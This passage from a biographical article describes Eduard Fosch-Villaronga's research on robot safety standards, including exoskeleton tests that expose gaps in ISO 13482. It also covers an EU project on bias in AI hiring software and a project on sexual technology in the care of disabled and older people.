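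In 2021 the researchers recommended that platforms ask users for their gender and, if they decline to answer, not infer it without consent. By 2025 they were proposing opt-outs, explicit consent or even bans in certain contexts. They had become skeptical of relying on transparency. On the desktop version of X, users had to go through several menus and enter a password to see their assigned gender, and the researchers found no way to see it in the mobile app. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, but using it may require them to reveal more about their gender to the company that guessed wrong. The researchers admit that X is unlikely to change, but hope their evidence will influence public debate, legal scrutiny and the design of other platforms.

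### The 2022 volume and the regular co-authors

Custers and Fosch-Villaronga edited *Law and Artificial Intelligence: Regulating AI and Applying AI in Legal Practice* (2022), a volume in T.M.C. Asser Press' series on information technology and law. The book covers both the rules for AI and the use of AI by lawyers. Its contributors discuss areas of public law, such as criminal and tax law, and of private law, such as liability and competition law.

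Fosch-Villaronga co-wrote three chapters. He and Custers wrote the introduction, "Humanizing machines". His chapter with Adam Poulsen, who co-wrote the Twitter pilot, covers diversity and inclusion in AI. The third, with Drukarch, is about AI in company boardrooms. Like the surgery articles, it deals with the legal consequences of giving a machine more autonomy, in this case a machine that helps run a company.

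He rarely publishes alone. His publication list at Leiden University shows a fairly stable group of co-authors besides Custers, each with a main shared subject:

- Hadassah Drukarch: healthcare robots, including the book *AI for Healthcare Robotics* (2022), and the use of robot tests to improve regulation.
- Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux: privacy and transparency in social robots and AI.
- Christoph Lutz: the same subjects, usually in articles with Tamò-Larrieux, and how Facebook users perceive algorithmic profiling.
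- Adam Poulsen: technology and LGBTQ+ people, and robots for the sexual needs of disabled and older people.
- Gianclaudio Malgieri: the ethics of AI from a queer perspective, and how companies bet on favorable interpretations of unsettled law.
- Carlotta Rigotti: fairness in AI for recruitment, the subject of the EU's BIAS project, and the regulation of sex robots.

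## Funded projects on robot testing, hiring algorithms and disability

At Leiden, Fosch-Villaronga won funding to try out a process he and Heldeweg had designed at Twente for passing experience with robots to the people who write the rules. His first grants were small. He won two in 2020, each worth €60,000 and each from a larger project funded by Horizon 2020, the EU's research program at the time. One paid for LIAISON, on what developers learn when they try to comply with the rules, and the other for PROPELLING, on what robot tests can reveal about the rules.

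### LIAISON: asking developers where the rules go wrong

LIAISON, the subject of the 2023 article by Drukarch and colleagues, ran from December 2020 to August 2021. It was part of COVR, a project on the safety of robots that share a space with people. COVR had built an online toolkit where developers select a robot type and a field of use and get the relevant directives and standards, test protocols, and a list of typical hazards.

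A toolkit like this rests on the assumption that the standards are right. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) asked in *Policy brief for standard and policy makers* whether it could also serve as a "data generator". Developers would use it to report contradictions or missing categories in the standards, and standards bodies would use the reports as evidence.

The team reviewed the literature, surveyed and interviewed developers, and consulted policymakers and standards bodies. It also held a workshop at a large robotics meeting, as Leiden University described in *eLaw engages the European robotics community in shaping the future* (2021). It concentrated on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, and on one standard each for rehabilitation and agricultural robots.

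Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025) report in *Science for Robot Policy* that many developers could not tell which rules applied to them. Assistive robots that were both care and medical devices caused particular trouble. Calleja, Drukarch and Fosch-Villaronga (2022) report in *Harnessing robot experimentation to optimize the regulatory framing of emerging robot technologies* that participants also wanted standards to cover more than physical safety, and mentioned privacy, liability and environmental sustainability.

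According to the 2025 article, LIAISON "proved" that developers can contribute valuable information about gaps in the rules. The project did show that developers know of problems, but it did not settle the harder questions of whether they would report them without a researcher asking and whether a standards body would act on the reports.

### PROPELLING: testing an exoskeleton in Madrid

PROPELLING's parent project, EUROBENCH, developed common tests for robots. It provided a test facility at Los Madroños hospital in Madrid and an Exo-H3, a motorized leg exoskeleton that also supports the trunk. Testers normally check whether a robot meets a standard, but Fosch-Villaronga, Drukarch and Carlos Calleja wanted to find out whether the standard, ISO 13482, covered what could go wrong with the robot.

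They had already found several gaps by reading the standard. Calleja and colleagues point out that it does not list fear of falling as a hazard, although a wheelchair user who stands up for the first time in years may well be frightened and walk differently as a result. It also treats collisions with walls and other fixed barriers as irrelevant to exoskeletons strapped to the body. It recommends designing for the typical body sizes of the intended users, but does not distinguish between women and men.

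The standard also has no guidance on when stopping a robot would be dangerous. Stopping is safe for most robots, but an exoskeleton that stops halfway up a flight of stairs may make its wearer fall. Every personal care robot must have a manual emergency stop, but makers need to add a protective stop, which can be automatic, only if their risk assessment shows a need for one. Some exoskeletons have the emergency stop button at the back, where the wearer may not be able to reach it.

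ISO acknowledges in the standard's introduction that more specific rules would require more data on different groups of people. PROPELLING was an attempt to collect some of that data.

In the first of two test weeks, volunteers walked on a treadmill in the exoskeleton for about six minutes. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which the researchers used to estimate stress and effort. In the 2022 article, the team reported four volunteers and said it had excluded people who reported a neurological disorder. In a later account, the team described three volunteers, including a man in his seventies who had used a wheelchair for about eight years after a stroke paralyzed one of his legs. The exoskeleton was not strong enough to support him, so the team compared one woman with one man.

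The woman's stress reached the top of the scale shortly after she started, while the man's stayed lower. She said before the test that she was not afraid of falling, but afterwards she said she was. The exoskeleton also hurt her hips, even at its widest setting, and made a shrieking noise as she walked. Her stress may have come from the poor fit as much as from fear of falling.

The second week was about protective stops. Sixteen people answered the first questionnaire, eight of them female and eight male, but three of them could not wear the exoskeleton:

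- a man whose shoulders, back and abdomen were too large for it
- a non-binary person with a short trunk and large breasts, on whom it would not close properly
- a woman with such a small build that she would have slipped through it

The other 13 stood up, sat down and walked on slopes while a researcher triggered stops from a tablet. They knew a stop would come, but not when. Afterwards, seven said a stop in a public space would concern them, six said the same about a stop while walking, and one had no concerns. The volunteers included students, interns and researchers connected with EUROBENCH, so their answers are weak evidence about people who cannot walk without such a device.

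The 2025 article draws strong conclusions from these two weeks. According to the article, the stress tests revealed that regulators should recognize fear of falling as a hazard, and the other tests revealed that abrupt stops can cause falls, particularly on stairs and slopes. Both conclusions are plausible, but the tests add little to the team's earlier reasons for them. The stress comparison involved only two people, and the second week's exercises included slopes but no stairs. The researchers had also written earlier that problems of fit kept them from reaching their goals on both topics.

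Their best-supported finding, which they had not set out to make, is that the adjustable exoskeleton does not fit everyone. One person unable to close it would have been enough to show this, and they found three among 16 volunteers. Those three were two of the eight female volunteers and one of the eight male ones, numbers too small to show how common the problem is or whether it affects women more. They also tested only one model.

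In 2023 Fosch-Villaronga, Calleja, Drukarch and a fourth author published a systematic review of the gaps in ISO 13482. According to the summary on the PROPELLING project's website, they consider the standard a substantial step toward regulating exoskeletons but conclude that it does not cover safety sufficiently, so a seemingly safe exoskeleton might still harm its wearer. That year the European Commission awarded Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch the gold medal of its Product Safety Award for their research on diversity in robot design, testing and standards. The jury considered their research a prime example of the gender inclusiveness that the Commission wants in standards.

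### Safe and Sound: five steps from a robot to a rule

A €1.5 million Starting Grant from the European Research Council let Fosch-Villaronga continue this work on a larger scale. He is the principal investigator of the project, Safe and Sound, which runs from June 2023 to 2028 and covers social robots and physical assistants such as exoskeletons. According to Leiden University, he wants to use the results for policy changes, design requirements and a charter of users' rights.

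*Science for Robot Policy* develops the Twente loop into a five-step procedure, the main result so far. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues took the idea of basing rules on scientific evidence from fields such as food and medicines, where regulators already do this.

Researchers first work out which rules govern a robot. The law has no general category for robots, so this depends on whether the robot counts as a machine, a toy or a medical device. They then look for risks that those rules don't cover. They draw on scientific publications, conversations with users, developers and policymakers, and "gray information" such as reports and manufacturers' websites.

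The third step is to test those risks. The article describes four settings, each less controlled and more realistic than the one before: simulators, testing zones, living labs and the market. Some problems appear only in the later settings. Pepper, a humanoid robot, usually works well under controlled conditions, but after some time in a crowd it has trouble recognizing speech because its fan is next to its microphones.

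The last two steps turn the results into information policymakers can use. Researchers sort the raw measurements and look for patterns, such as the settings where a robot most often fails. "Knowledge brokers", people who understand both the science and the policy process, then explain why the patterns matter and what to do about them. They would tell a standards committee whether a clause needs to change and give a developer a benchmark to meet.

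The article does not follow any exoskeleton hazard through all five steps. Its example of the protective stop comes closest, and shows which steps have been worked on.

| Step | What it means for a protective stop | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the rules | ISO 13482 covers exoskeletons for everyday use; a maker that follows it can presume that it meets the EU's machinery directive | Done |
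| 2. Identify the risk | A stop at the wrong moment could make the wearer fall, and the standard has no guidance on this | Done, from the literature and the standard |
| 3. Test it | Trigger stops in different situations and measure balance and stress | Tried in one testing zone with 13 people; simulators, living labs and market data are still proposals |
| 4. Find the pattern | Work out which stops cause a loss of balance, and for which users | Tried on a small scale; 13 people are too few for comparing groups |
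| 5. Advise | Propose, for example, that an exoskeleton on a slope should hold its position instead of cutting power | The team has written a policy brief and general recommendations; a specific rule like this one is hypothetical |

LIAISON and PROPELLING both predate the procedure and neither tested all of it, though Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues use them to argue that it works. LIAISON consulted people without testing robots, and PROPELLING had too few volunteers for the fourth step to produce much.

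For the future, the article proposes asking stakeholders whether the results are useful, and counting publications, citations and successful replications by other researchers. Publications and citations would show that academics had noticed the procedure, but not that it had served its purpose of improving rules and reducing the number of people who get hurt.

Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors acknowledge that the Twente proposal has a weak point, since companies may still keep accidents quiet. Test facilities are also expensive to maintain. The researchers hope that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, will adopt their model.

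CORDIS's *Towards Evidence-based Policies for Safe and Sound Robots*, a progress report on the EU's portal for research results, covers the Safe and Sound project up to November 2025, the middle of its five years. It lists the five-step model, clearer definitions of mobile servants and physical assistants, and a map of regulatory gaps drawn up with developers, policymakers and users. The team had also extended the idea of safety to psychological and social risks, including those of robots that try to recognize emotions. The robot tests, which distinguish the project from ordinary legal research, had advanced least and were still in preparation.

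### The revision of ISO 13482

The team has a chance to get its findings into ISO 13482 as the standard is revised. Fosch-Villaronga and his colleagues belong to the ISO working group on safety requirements for service robots. He has criticized the standard's categories since at least 2016, partly because it covers non-medical robots but never defines "personal care", a term that sounds medical.

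The 2024 draft of the new version drops the personal care category, according to Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues. This change best matches his criticism, but it does not prove that he influenced the draft, because other researchers had also found gaps in the standard and called for a new one.

The 2025 article mentions a recommendation that ISO give manufacturers more guidance on users with different bodies, but not that the committee accepted it. CORDIS describes the PROPELLING team's findings only as "positioned to inform" the revision. Neither source mentions a new clause on the hazards the project studied, such as fear of falling and protective stops.

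In 2020 he also served on a European Commission subgroup on AI, connected products and other new challenges in product safety. The subgroup contributed to the revision of the EU's General Product Safety Directive.

### BIAS: artificial intelligence in hiring

Software that ranks job applicants can learn prejudices from an employer's past decisions. BIAS, a four-year project that began in 2022, studies how to detect and reduce such bias. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology coordinates it. The EU is paying €4.65 million for the project through Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, and eLaw's share is €416,250, or about 9%. Fosch-Villaronga leads eLaw's part and has written most of his articles for the project with Carlotta Rigotti.

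A wrong guess about someone's gender can do more harm in hiring than on Twitter, because that person could miss out on a job. Leiden University lists several publications, including a 2024 report on a survey and expert interviews, a 2024 article on fairness in AI recruitment, and a 2025 review of methods for detecting bias in non-English language models. These methods do not transfer easily between languages. For example, the English word "nurse" has no grammatical gender, but in Spanish a nurse is either an "enfermera" or an "enfermero", so a test has to distinguish grammatical gender from prejudice.

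In 2026 Rigotti, Fosch-Villaronga and two co-authors published "Law and AI in hiring" in *ILR Review*, a journal of work and employment research. It is about lessons on risks and rights from the EU's experience. EU law combines rules based on risk with individual rights. The AI Act classifies software that filters or evaluates applicants as high-risk, which creates duties for its provider and for the employer before anyone applies. Data protection and discrimination law give applicants rights.

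The rights are hard to use because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved and cannot see how it treated everyone else. The duties can protect her even if she doesn't complain, but for hiring software they depend largely on companies' assessments of their own products. The two approaches need each other, because an applicant's lawsuit can expose a careless assessment, and the records the AI Act requires can give her the evidence to sue.

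Fosch-Villaronga also takes part in AI:Liner, a European project on the responsible use of data in managing sewers.

### Disability, sexuality and robots

The Dutch Research Council awarded Fosch-Villaronga a Vidi grant of €850,000 for his newest project, Sex, Care & Robots, which examines whether sex robots could have a place in the care of disabled and older people. He and Adam Poulsen published articles on this subject in 2020 and 2021. The project began in April 2026 and runs until 2031, with Fosch-Villaronga as principal investigator.

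He starts from the claim that sexual rights are human rights. "Sexuality is not a luxury, it's part of what makes us human," he says in Leiden University's *VIDI Grant for Eduard Fosch-Villaronga to work on Sex, Care & Robots*. He thinks care institutions tend to manage the sexuality of people with disabilities instead of supporting it. In an interview for Leiden University's *Vidi grants for research on sexual intimacy using robots*, he says that assistive technology helps people move, communicate, eat and dress, but rarely with intimacy.

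The scope of this argument depends on what a sexual right requires of other people. It could require a care home not to stop a resident from having a sexual life, which might include using a device in private. It could also require someone to provide the device or pay for it, which is much harder to establish. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges states to offer disabled people the same sexual and reproductive healthcare as everyone else, but it does not mention sexual pleasure or technology for it.

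The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who helped start the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, argues that sex robots imitate the relationship between a buyer and a prostitute, in which only the buyer's wishes count, and that they encourage men to see women as objects. Chantal Cox-George and Susan Bewley, two British doctors, looked in 2018 for studies of the robots' health effects and found none. They advised against using the robots in care until someone had tested the supposed benefits. Critics also worry that a robot could replace human company, a danger Fosch-Villaronga himself raised in his thesis.

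He looks for the conditions under which such technology would be acceptable, rather than assuming that it is. Leiden University's *Sex, Care & Robots* sets out three tasks: documenting the experiences of people with disabilities, examining international, EU and Dutch law, and assessing what assistive and sexual technologies could contribute. He plans to begin with the first task, listening to disability organizations, sexology experts and care communities before any decision about robots. The legal work starts from a 2025 article on sex robots and the AI Act that he wrote with Rigotti.

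This answers some of the objections better than others. Surveys and interviews can show whether disabled people want such devices, and what they would prefer instead. The two doctors would require evidence on whether a robot relieves loneliness or deepens it, which would mean following people who use one. Richardson objects to the effect on women in general, which no benefit to the user can cancel. A device that does not look like a woman would avoid much of her criticism, and the project covers all kinds of sexual technologies, so Fosch-Villaronga does not have to defend the humanoid ones.
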